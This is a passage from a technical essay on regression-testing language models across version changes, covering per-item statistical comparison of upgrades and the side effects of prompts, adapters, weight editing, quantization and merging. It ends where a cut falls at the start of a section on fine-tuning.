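With a language model, the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. Some of this variation is deliberate because the software usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely word. Even then, a shared online service may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

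In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) measured how much a model's answers vary when nothing has visibly changed. They sent 100 requests asking a model to rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests a day later. 78 of the rankings matched in full, although the technical details returned with each answer were identical. In a follow-up, rankings matched about 80% of the time both within a day and between days, so an overnight update was not the cause. A likely explanation is that shared servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly alters the arithmetic.

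The task made the problem look worse than it was, because many candidates were nearly tied and swapping two neighbours counted as a mismatch. The top-ranked candidate matched in 95 of the 100 cases. But Zhu and Zhang had set a pass mark of 99% full agreement before measuring the normal variation, and the service could not meet it. They estimate that a pilot using about 2% of the study's calls would have revealed this. A maintainer should compare repeated runs of the unchanged model before deciding how much a new version may differ.

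Exact comparison also fails when the variation is harmless, since two good summaries of a document rarely use the same words. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) suggests measuring similarity of meaning instead, but somebody then has to decide how similar the outputs must be. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes ignoring wording and looking for broken constraints, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends checking the recorded actions. If a user asks about events in a city, the test checks whether the agent ran the right search, whatever language it answered in.

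The hardest difference to deal with is that a model has no equivalent of the shared path through Feathers's function. A model that answers a question correctly may still fail when a user rephrases the question. *ReliableEval*, by Lior, Habba and colleagues, describes language models as highly sensitive to rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged, and recommends testing a sample of wordings. A model's output is a narrow interface, but changing the weights can alter any answer that passes through it. Tests are therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle inputs unlike the ones tested.

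### Building the record

The maintainer first chooses the test cases. A random sample of logged requests, where privacy rules allow it, represents normal use. It will miss rare but important uses, so the maintainer adds these by hand, along with cases based on past failures and on constraints found in the earlier search, such as the date format that the payroll program expects. Important cases should be tested in several wordings. The random sample should be kept separate from the hand-picked cases, because only the random sample can be used to estimate how often something happens in normal use.

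Some useful tests don't require knowing the correct answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input and checks that the effect on the answer makes sense. For example, changing the applicant's name in a loan application shouldn't change the decision.

The maintainer then runs every case repeatedly, using the prompt, settings and software that real users get, and checks the format and content of each answer separately. A program can easily and exactly check format, such as whether an answer has the required fields or puts the date in the right order. Judging whether the answer is correct may require a person or another model, and the maintainer has to estimate and correct for an automatic judge's errors. Separate results help with the repair because a small change to the prompt or the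 program that receives the answers may fix a format problem but is less likely to fix wrong answers.

The maintainer should store the model's full answers along with the prompts, settings, model name and date. Suppose a colleague discovers after the change that another program relies on every answer ending in a full stop. Even if the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the maintainer can use the stored answers to count how often it did this, which a table of passes and failures would not show.

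Recordings can also be used to test the code around an agent's model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's exchanges with its model and other software, then replays them without calling the model. Tests built from six recorded failures, with simulated model calls, failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code in all six cases. Replaying can't show how a new model would behave, because the recorded answers came from the old one.

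Each recorded behaviour needs to be labelled as behaviour to keep, a known fault, or undecided. If a behaviour labelled as one to keep changes, the release should be blocked until somebody has examined the change. The same rule should apply to undecided behaviour until the maintainer has asked the people who might depend on it. The maintainer can also check that the tests are able to fail, for instance by deleting part of the prompt and making sure that the relevant tests fail.

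### A method for detecting changes item by item

The record lets a team compare each case before and after the change. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) did this for three upgrades between OpenAI models: GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 directly to Sol. They used 900 public test items, including 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, giving 135,000 answers. The request settings were the same except for the model's name.

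For each item, Xu and Wu compared the number of passes before and after the upgrade using Fisher's exact test. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven if the versions were equally good. Because running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged items on average. It sorts the *p*-values of *m* items from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with a cutoff of 0.05 × *i*/*m*. It flags the last item whose *p*-value is at or below its cutoff, along with every item before it.

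They also required the pass rate to have changed by at least 20 percentage points. Items that met both conditions counted as reliably improved or reliably regressed. If the 95% confidence interval for the change lay entirely between −20 and +20 points, the item counted as practically equivalent. The rest were inconclusive.

To check the whole method, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 answers from two versions, shuffled the version labels and repeated the analysis. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of upgrade and benchmark. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the method found no changed items.

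### One item worked through

Suppose an item passed 45 of 50 runs before an upgrade and 33 of 50 after it:

| | Passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 5 |
| After | 33 | 17 |

The pass rate fell from 90% to 66%. This drop of 24 points exceeds the 20-point threshold.

There were 22 failures in 100 runs. If the upgrade made no difference, these failures would be scattered at random between the two groups of 50. The probability that exactly *k* of them would land in the "before" group is

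C(22, *k*) × C(78, 50 − *k*) / C(100, 50),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding the results for *k* = 0 to 5 gives about 0.0035. An equally lopsided split in the other direction is just as likely, so the *p*-value is about 0.007.

The cutoff for this *p*-value depends on the results for the other items. In the mathematics comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at least 25 of the 100 items passed the statistical test, so the cutoff was at least 0.05 × 25/100 = 0.0125, and this item would have counted as reliably regressed. If it had been the only item out of 100 with a small *p*-value, the cutoff would have been 0.0005, and the item would have been inconclusive.

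It is clearer that the pass rate fell than by how much. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 40 points for the drop. The 20-point threshold applies to the observed change, so passing it doesn't establish that the true pass rate fell by 20 points.

### What the averages concealed

Every combination of upgrade and benchmark contained both reliable improvements and reliable regressions:

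| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Items improved | Items regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
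| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average score rose most in mathematics, from 45.7% for GPT-5.4 to 53.0% for GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the items. A company that looked only at the average would have approved this upgrade, even if its own work resembled those items.

The instruction-following results show why format needs its own score. IFBench's strict scoring requires exact compliance, while its loose scoring allows a fixed set of formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Nearly all the decline therefore came from answers that were acceptable apart from their formatting. A person might not notice the formatting errors, but a program that requires an exact format could stop working.

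These percentages may not be typical of other work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many questions that the models got right only some of the time, which makes changes easier to find. A maintainer shouldn't select cases this way, because users may depend on something the old model always gets right. The study also covers only one company's models. The researchers tested the models one after another, so a change in the service during those two weeks could look like a difference between versions, and shuffling the labels can't separate the two.

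*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier study of smaller open models, gives some independent support. Cacioli ran 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times on each of four models. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but performance reliably improved or worsened on 21% and 28% of the questions, respectively. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, because shuffling the labels could produce as many regressions as Cacioli observed.

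### How many runs are enough

One run of each version doesn't reliably show which individual items changed. Xu and Wu drew one answer at random from each set of 50 and looked for items that went from right to wrong. This caught only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions and flagged 88 other items, including eight that had reliably improved. In Cacioli's tests of the Llama models, single runs at temperature zero missed 179 of 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes they flagged were within normal variation.

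The number of runs limits how small a drop Fisher's test can detect. The table below assumes that the old version passed every run and that the maintainer tests only one item, at a 5% cutoff.

| Runs per version | Most passes the new version can have for the drop to count |
|---|---|
| 3 | None: even 0 out of 3 isn't enough |
| 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 50 | 44 |

With many items, the correction for false alarms usually makes the requirement stricter. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) concludes that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. Cacioli reports that three runs are enough for a reliability of 0.90, but this figure describes how consistently repeated runs separate easy questions from hard ones across a whole benchmark. High reliability of this kind is fairly easy to reach when the models always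 get many of the questions right and many others wrong. It doesn't mean that three runs can show whether a model's performance on a particular question has changed.

Fifty runs of 300 cases means 15,000 requests per version, which may be too many. The maintainer can make fewer requests by running every case ten times and then running the suspicious ones another 50 times on both versions. The maintainer should judge those cases on the new runs alone, because cases picked for looking bad tend to look better the second time even if nothing has changed.

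### "No difference found" and "shown equivalent"

A test that finds no significant change may have used too little data to detect one. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors against treating such a result as proof of no effect. Their later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), gives the example of a trial in which researchers concluded that removing children's adenoids was ineffective against ear infections, even though the confidence interval included an 18-point reduction in risk.

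The same thing can happen with a model. Here are three possible results for an item that passed 45 of 50 runs before the change, with approximate confidence intervals:

| Passes after | Change (points) | *p*-value | 95% interval (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 of 50 | −24 | 0.007 | −40 to −8 | Regressed, if it meets the cutoff |
| 40 of 50 | −10 | 0.26 | −24 to +4 | Inconclusive |
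| 44 of 50 | −2 | 1.0 | −14 to +10 | Equivalent within 20 points |

Neither of the last two shows a significant change, but only the last rules out a drop of 20 points. Of Xu and Wu's 2,700 comparisons, 375 were inconclusive. A maintainer should not count inconclusive items as unchanged.

To show equivalence, the maintainer first decides how large a change is acceptable, then collects enough data to rule out anything larger. A margin of 20 percentage points is far too wide for an output that feeds a payroll system. For an item with a 90% pass rate, a 5-point margin requires about 277 runs per version, even if the two versions perform identically in the test.

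*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied this distinction to models that grade essays. It tested five changes of model version and could not show that a measure of grading agreement stayed equivalent in any of them. The measure clearly moved in four. In the fifth, between two Llama models, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, so the data showed neither a change nor equivalence.

### What zero failures allow

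A clean test result also leaves room for failures. As in the search for rare behaviour, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the true failure rate. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who hadn't seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

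A model that handles 300 random requests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, but a service that receives a million requests a month could still have 1,000 failures a month.

The trials have to be independent, and repeated runs of one prompt don't count as separate samples of users' requests. If 20 prompts each pass 50 times, the maintainer has 1,000 passing answers but only 20 requests. The failure rate for each prompt could still be as high as about 6%. The failure rate for requests in general could be as high as about 14%, even if the prompts were a random sample and each one's result were certain. The 14% limit comes from the exact formula, because 20 requests are too few for the approximation.

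The rule also holds only if the checks catch every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If an automatic check catches only half of the bad answers, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### Preserved faults and missed cases

Characterization tests can preserve a model's faults, which may include unfair treatment of some users. In Xu and Wu's comparisons, 255 of the 457 reliable changes were improvements, so a test suite that blocked every change would have blocked more improvements than regressions. Labelling known faults mostly solves this, because the team can then let those answers change while keeping the rest, but it takes work. The upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 reliably changed 148 of the 900 items, and in a real application someone would have to review any that weren't already labelled.

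A more serious objection is that undocumented constraints often involve behaviour nobody has thought to test. Past upgrades don't help much in guessing what to test. Cacioli found almost no relationship between the questions that changed in the Llama upgrade and those that changed in the Qwen upgrade. Llama got worse at physics, while Qwen got worse at law.

Researchers have also tried to predict which answers an upgrade will break. Sheng and Lu (*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, 2026) compared signals such as the new model's confidence and how much its word probabilities had shifted. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while the shift in probabilities more often helped with harder mathematics and code. These signals can help a maintainer decide which cases to test more heavily, but they can't show that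 untested cases are safe. They also require access to the model's internal values, which commercial services often withhold.

Random samples of real requests reduce the problem because nobody has to anticipate what is in them, and the maintainer can run new checks on the stored answers later. Neither helps with kinds of requests that are missing from the sample. For those, the maintainer has to rely on a staged release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first.

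## Changing the weights or leaving them alone

Once the record is complete, the maintainer has to decide where to make the change. In ordinary code, Feathers uses the term "seam" for a place where a programmer can change what a program does without editing the code there. For example, if a function receives today's date as an input instead of reading the computer's clock, a tester can give it any date without changing the function. Every seam has an "enabling point" where someone chooses which behaviour to use. In this example, it is the line that passes in the date.

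The software around a trained model can change the text that goes in, check the text that comes out, or attach an adapter, all without altering the original weights. Inside the weights, there is no separate place to change a single fact or habit, because the same weights serve many behaviours at once.

### Reach and reversibility

| Option | Answers it can change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | All answers given with that prompt | Restore the old text |
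| Retrieved documents | Answers for which the software fetches a document | Remove the document |
| Output filter | Answers that the filter blocks or rewrites | Switch it off |
| Removable adapter | All answers given while it is loaded | Unload it |
| Weight edit | Potentially any answer | Reload the saved weights |
| Full retraining | Any answer | Return to the old model, if somebody kept it |

The first four options leave the original weights intact, so a team can undo them quickly. In ordinary code, a seam often also confines a change to one component, but a model's seams do this less reliably. For example, an instruction to answer briefly applies to every request and may make the model drop a field that the payroll program expects.

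An output filter has the narrowest reach, since it can't affect an answer it lets through. It also can't teach the model anything, and a program that needs a date may fail if it receives a block notice instead.

Weight edits are harder to undo than they look. A team that saved the numbers it added can undo an edit by subtracting them. But if it calculated later edits from the already edited weights, subtracting the first one produces a combination nobody has tested, so keeping a full copy of the weights from before the edit is safer. Teams that use a model through a supplier's online service usually have only the first three options, plus whatever fine-tuning the supplier offers.

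### How an adapter works

The most common type of adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In a layer that multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, training leaves *W* fixed and learns two smaller matrices, *A* and *B*, so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million weights. If *A* has 8 rows and *B* has 8 columns, together they have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

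Removing *BA* restores the original layer exactly. Engineers sometimes add *BA* into *W* to make the model run faster, but they can then remove the adapter only if they have kept the original *W*.

A small adapter can have large effects. Its inner width limits how many independent ways the layer's output can change, but not how much it changes or which requests are affected. Those depend largely on the training examples, as in any other fine-tuning.

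### Twelve ways to add a fact

*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these options on one task. The researchers fed 283 findings about cancer treatments, published from 2025 onwards, to five models in 48 weekly batches. The models had 4 or 8 billion parameters, and two were specialised in medicine. Each finding said whether one treatment was better than, worse than or no different from another. The researchers then tested the models with the question used for the update, a reworded version, a version with the treatments in reverse order, and open-ended requests for comparisons and recommendations.

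They also measured damage to general abilities, which they divided into competence (such as knowledge and reasoning), behavioural preferences, and compliance with instructions and formats. The table gives averages over the five models. Gains are in percentage points, and losses are percentages of the unedited model's performance.

| Method | Where the change is | Gain, same question | Gain, reworded | Loss: competence | Loss: preferences | Loss: compliance |
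|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Weights | −10 | −17 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 82.3 |
| MEMIT | Weights | +21 | +12 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 39.4 |
| WISE | Side memory | +14 | +7 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 11.2 |
| GRACE | Side memory | +46 | +1 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| MEMOIR | Side memory | +60 | +51 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| LoRA-Merge | Adapter | +51 | +39 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| O-LoRA | Adapter | +63 | +50 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
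| SEEKR | Adapter | +64 | +51 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| IKE | Examples in the prompt | +51 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyword search | Documents in the prompt | +11 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search by meaning | Documents in the prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A twelfth method, in which the model wrote its own searches, performed much like the other two search methods.

The two methods that edited the weights directly did by far the most damage. They also lowered scores on other facts about the same group of cancers, by 38 points for AlphaEdit and 27 for MEMIT. The zeros at the bottom are weaker evidence than they look, because Thede and colleagues assigned them on the grounds that these methods don't alter the weights. They did not measure whether the extra text in the prompt affected other tasks.

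The adapters' small losses, of 3.5% to 5.6%, may overstate the real damage. The scoring counted every decline but treated every improvement as zero, so random variation alone would produce a positive loss. GRACE left neighbouring facts almost untouched and still scored between 1.8 and 3.9.

Adapters did badly on one model, which the average doesn't show. They changed scores for neighbouring facts by less than 1.5 points on four models, but lowered them by 21 to 31 points on Bio-Medical-Llama-3. The researchers had chosen the training settings on general models and reused them on the medical versions. This may have contributed to the drop, although the other medical model got its settings the same way and had no such drop. Settings that suit a parent model may not suit the models derived from it.

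Retrieval failed mostly because the search missed the right study. Keyword searches returned it among the first three results only 40% of the time for the original question, and never for requests for a recommendation. When the researchers supplied the right abstract directly, scores rose by an average of 28 points on the original question and 40 on recommendations. No method that stored the finding in weights, adapters or side memory produced a meaningful gain on recommendations. Retrieved documents are therefore a reasonable first choice for adding a new fact, provided the maintainer tests the search separately.

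The three side memories that the researchers tested don't run on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models quickly. They took roughly 100 to 500 seconds to answer one set of test questions, while most methods that could use vLLM took 2 to 10 seconds.

### How a weight edit works

People still edit weights because the result needs no extra software, takes up no space in the prompt and can work on a device with no connection to a document store. Researchers usually explain weight editing by treating part of a layer as a store of keys and values. The layer turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the key *k*, and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get another list, the value *v* = *Wk*. If the key represents "the capital of France", the value makes the model more likely to output "Paris".

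ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits one such association in four steps:

1. Find a suitable layer. The engineer scrambles the model's internal signal for the subject, so that it loses the right answer, then restores the original signal at one place at a time. Places that bring the answer back are candidates.
2. Run the model on text about the subject and read off the key *k*.
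3. Search for a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer.
4. Change *W* so that it returns *v* for *k*, while disturbing its output for other keys as little as possible.

The last step requires other keys to compare with, so the engineer runs the model on a sample of ordinary text, usually from Wikipedia. For each sample key *q*, the engineer calculates the matrix *qq*ᵀ, which multiplies every number in *q* by every other. Adding these up gives a matrix *C*, which records how strongly the sample uses each direction in the space of keys. The new weights are

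*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

Multiplying *W*′ by *k* gives exactly *v*, as intended. For any other key *q*, the output shifts by

(*v* − *Wk*) × (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q*) / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

Every output therefore moves in the same direction, *v* − *Wk*, by an amount that depends on its key *q*, which is why the update is called rank-one. The amount is zero only when *k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*q* = 0, so one edit usually changes the layer's output for a great many inputs, most of them slightly.

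*ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a related result about how much an edit must disturb the sample. The smallest total disturbance that achieves the edit is ‖*v* − *Wk*‖² / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*), where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Edits disturb the sample less when the key points in a direction that the sample rarely uses. But the formula doesn't count disturbance to text missing from the sample.

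### The sample stands in for the undocumented constraints

Later methods protect the sample more strictly. AlphaEdit identifies the directions that the sample's keys use most and removes them from the update, so the layer's output for those keys barely changes. A small example with two-number keys and a single output shows the effect.

Suppose the maintainer wants to raise the output for the key (0.6, 0.8) by 1 and protect the output for the key (1, 0). An update (*a*, *b*) changes the output for a key by *a* times its first number plus *b* times its second. Protecting (1, 0) requires *a* = 0. The edit then requires 0.8*b* = 1, so *b* = 1.25 and the update is (0, 1.25). This update also raises the output for (0, 1), a key that nobody listed, by 1.25.

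| Method | Update | Shift for (0.6, 0.8) | Shift for (1, 0) | Shift for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest update, no protection | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| ROME, with 100 sample keys at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) | (0.009, 1.243) | 1 | 0.009 | 1.243 |
| Full protection of (1, 0) | (0, 1.25) | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |

Protecting the listed key increased the damage to the unlisted one from 0.8 to 1.25. The edit has to change the weights in some direction, and the method steers it towards directions that the sample leaves out. A real layer has thousands of directions, so an edit has much more room to avoid other behaviour, but the method still can't detect a constraint that the sample doesn't exercise. If (0, 1) is the key for an invoice that arrives only in January, and the sample consists of encyclopedia articles, the calculation doesn't protect that key.

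When maintainers choose the sample, they are therefore guessing what matters. They can improve the guess by adding logged requests and the cases from their characterization tests. They should keep some of these requests out of the sample and use them to test the edited model, because requests in the sample are likely to pass even if the edit has damaged similar ones.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *CrispEdit*, calling the sample a "proxy" for the abilities they want to keep. Their method is designed to preserve the model's loss on the sample, whereas AlphaEdit is designed to preserve a layer's output, even though many changes in that output never affect the final answer. For a small change in the weights *d*, the change in CrispEdit's measure of loss is approximately ½*d*ᵀ*Gd*, where *G* is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.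 The method trains the model on the new facts and, at every step, removes the part of the update that points in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

The researchers prove that this allows every update that strictly protecting the layer's output would allow, and often more. The extra freedom makes edits easier, but it also makes the method rely more on the sample. If no sample text tests a behaviour, an edit that destroys it won't raise the measured loss.

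Ikram and colleagues varied the sample from 10 to 100,000 texts and found that about 100 were enough to preserve scores on five public benchmarks. With no sample, the scores fell sharply. The result is encouraging for broad abilities such as arithmetic, which many kinds of text may exercise. None of the five benchmarks tests a rare date format, so the result is little evidence of whether the model would still handle one.

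### What happens as edits accumulate

A maintainer who edits weights once will probably do it again. Strictly protecting past edits also leaves fewer directions for new ones, because each new edit has to avoid the keys of all the earlier edits. In the two-number example, protecting both (1, 0) and (0, 1) makes any further edit impossible.

Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, tested seven editing methods on three models that write code. They invented 140 changes to Python functions, such as a new name or an extra required argument, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. The figures below are the share of tasks involving unchanged functions that the edited models solved in at least one of five attempts, averaged over the three models. The unedited models solved them all.

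| Method | After one edit | After successive edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE (side memory) | 89% | 89% |
| A-GRACE (side memory) | 89% | 32% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 87% | 36% |
| MALMEN (a second network predicts the edit) | 65% | 0% |
| PMET (weight edit) | 58% | 0% |
| ROME (weight edit) | 52% | 0% |
| MEMIT (weight edit) | 49% | 0% |

Some of the edited models could no longer write code of any kind. One repeated the Python keyword "def" over and over.

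GRACE survived because it leaves the weights alone and stores each edit in a separate table, which it consults when a key is close enough to a stored one. This design also limits what GRACE can do, and a method can look safe because it has barely changed the model. On problems that a model could solve only by using the changed function, GRACE succeeded in 10% to 20% of cases, and no other method did better than 20%. The figures from Thede and colleagues show the same weakness, with a gain of 46 points on the exact question and almost none on a rewording.

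Ordinary success rates can hide this. Chhetri and colleagues found that the model's code often passed its tests by avoiding the changed function. In one comparison, with GRACE on CodeLlama, 41% of problems passed, but only 13% used the new version. If other software depends on how the model reaches its answer, tests of an edit should check that too.

Newer techniques do better in comparisons that their inventors ran. After 500 successive edits with ManiEdit, each adding a passage of text, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 went from 93.8% to 94.2% accuracy at judging a sentence's sentiment, and from 83.6% to 82.5% at judging whether a sentence is grammatical. With two competing methods, accuracy on both tasks dropped to nearly zero within 100 edits, and with a third it did so by 500. Guessing would score about half on these two-choice tasks, so scores near zero suggest that the models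 had stopped giving usable answers.

Ikram and colleagues applied 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. The table shows results for one of their three sets of facts. Llama answered in its own words, and another model judged the answers.

| Method | Edits that worked | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.1% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
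| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| LoRA adapter | 9.1% | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

Fine-tuning left general knowledge scores almost unchanged but lowered mathematics scores by more than 23 points, so a maintainer who ran only the knowledge test would have missed the damage. CrispEdit's lead also depends on how the prompt is worded. On another of the three sets, when the prompt didn't present the task as question answering, AlphaEdit's edits worked 73.9% of the time and CrispEdit's 28.4%.

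Researchers who design a method usually know best how to tune it, and may tune competing methods less well. MedKIT is a partly independent check, since its team wasn't introducing a new method, although one member had helped to create GRACE. AlphaEdit did much worse in MedKIT's tests than in the CrispEdit comparison. MedKIT didn't test CrispEdit or ManiEdit, so their good results still need independent confirmation.

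The order of edits can also matter. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, changed the weights of OLMo-7B to stop it reproducing passages of its training text. They applied the same 100 edits in three different orders and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text well. Perplexity started at 16.6 and had risen by an average of 1.3 after 50 edits. After 100 edits, it had risen by 1.5 in one order and 108 in another. Testing each edit separately would not reveal this, so a team should repeat the full set of tests as edits build up and save copies of the model that it can restore.

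### Why ordinary locality scores miss the damage

Researchers usually measure the locality of an edit by asking the model about unrelated facts. Some tests require the edited model to produce a reference answer word for word, while others check only whether it prefers the old answer to the newly inserted one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that the word-for-word test is too strict and the comparison too lenient. On one popular set of questions, Llama 3's answers agreed with the reference answers only about 33% of the time before any editing.

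To see whether the scores respond to real changes, the researchers made 2,000 edits with MEMIT and varied the strength of the protection for the sample by a factor of 10,000. The score for preferring the old answer stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%. They then compared the model with its earlier version by checking whether the most likely next word after each question was still the same. It was the same for 95.4% of questions with the strongest protection and 74.1% with the weakest. On a second set of questions, this figure fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, while the usual scores varied by only about five points.

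The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two methods. On the second set, the usual word-by-word score was 45.3% for AlphaEdit and 43.3% for MEMIT, which suggests that AlphaEdit disturbed the model less. But the model's most likely next word stayed the same for only 32.6% of questions after AlphaEdit, compared with 46.0% after MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues look only at the first word of the answer, and a different first word can begin an equally good sentence. Their measure therefore shows how much the model has changed, but not how much harm this has done. It is still the better starting point for a maintainer because, like a characterization test, it compares the model with its own past behaviour.

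Broad benchmarks can also miss side effects close to the edit. Hakimi and colleagues found that scores on general tasks changed by less than 0.4 points after each separate request to suppress a passage. But in other contexts where the model had correctly predicted the suppressed words, the edits damaged 19% of the predictions, and a stronger version damaged 53%. Tests for side effects are therefore most useful on requests that share the edit's words, names or format.

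### Compression and merging

A maintainer who compresses a model wants its behaviour to stay the same. Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If a group of weights runs from −1 to 1, those values are about 0.13 apart, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.07. If a single outlier stretches the range to −8 to 8, the values are more than 1 apart, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.53. Engineers reduce this problem by giving small groups of weights separate scales.

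Many quantization methods also use a sample of text, called calibration data, to choose rounded weights that keep each layer's output on that sample as close as possible to the original. The sample serves the same purpose as the protected inputs in a weight edit and has the same weakness.

Pruning, which sets some weights to zero or removes whole units, often uses such a sample too. One common rule scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input in the sample, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. For example, if a layer has weights (1, 2) and the sample contains only the key (1, 0), the rule removes the second weight, even though it is larger, because its input is always zero in the sample. The layer's output for (1, 0) is still 1, but its output for (0, 1) falls from 2 to 0. Similarly, pruning with a sample of English text could remove weights that matter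 mainly for Danish.

Rounding errors can also change answers that depended on a narrow choice. If the two most likely next words have scores of 2.00 and 1.98, a shift of 0.03 can swap them, and the rest of the answer follows from a different word. The average test score can hide such changes, as it did in the upgrades that Xu and Wu compared. Compression can also remove properties that ordinary tests don't cover, such as the watermarks that Casper and colleagues reviewed. A compressed model therefore needs the same item-by-item comparison as any other new version, on the hardware and software that will run it.

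Engineers usually merge models by averaging their weights. Merging works best when the models share a parent, again because the units in a layer have no natural order. Suppose that in one model the first hidden unit copies the input *x*₁, the second copies *x*₂, and the output is the first unit. Another model has the two units in the opposite order and outputs the second, so both models return *x*₁. Averaging their weights changes both units and the output to (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2. For an input of (1, 0), both originals return 1 and the merged model returns 0.5.

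A shared parent normally keeps the units lined up, but side effects can still add up. If the acceptable limit is 2, two separate edits that each shift the output for the unlisted key (0, 1) by 1.25 are both within it, but adding both changes to the parent shifts the output by 2.5. Averaging the two models would keep the shift at 1.25, but it would also halve each intended change unless the other model happened to share it.

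In the MedKIT test of merging over time, LoRA-Merge combined each week's adapter with the earlier ones without restricting how they overlapped. Compared with before any updates, its accuracy was 39 points higher on the newest findings but only 16 points higher on earlier ones. SEEKR, which replayed examples from earlier weeks during training, gained 51 points on the newest findings and 30 on earlier ones.

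## Fine-tuning without losing behaviour nobody wrote down

Fine-tuning suits changes that are too broad for a weight edit, such as a new style of answer or a new task. The maintainer supplies examples and training adjusts the weights to fit them, so the maintainer doesn't need to know where the model stores a behaviour, but also doesn't choose which other behaviours change.

### Why training on one task changes others

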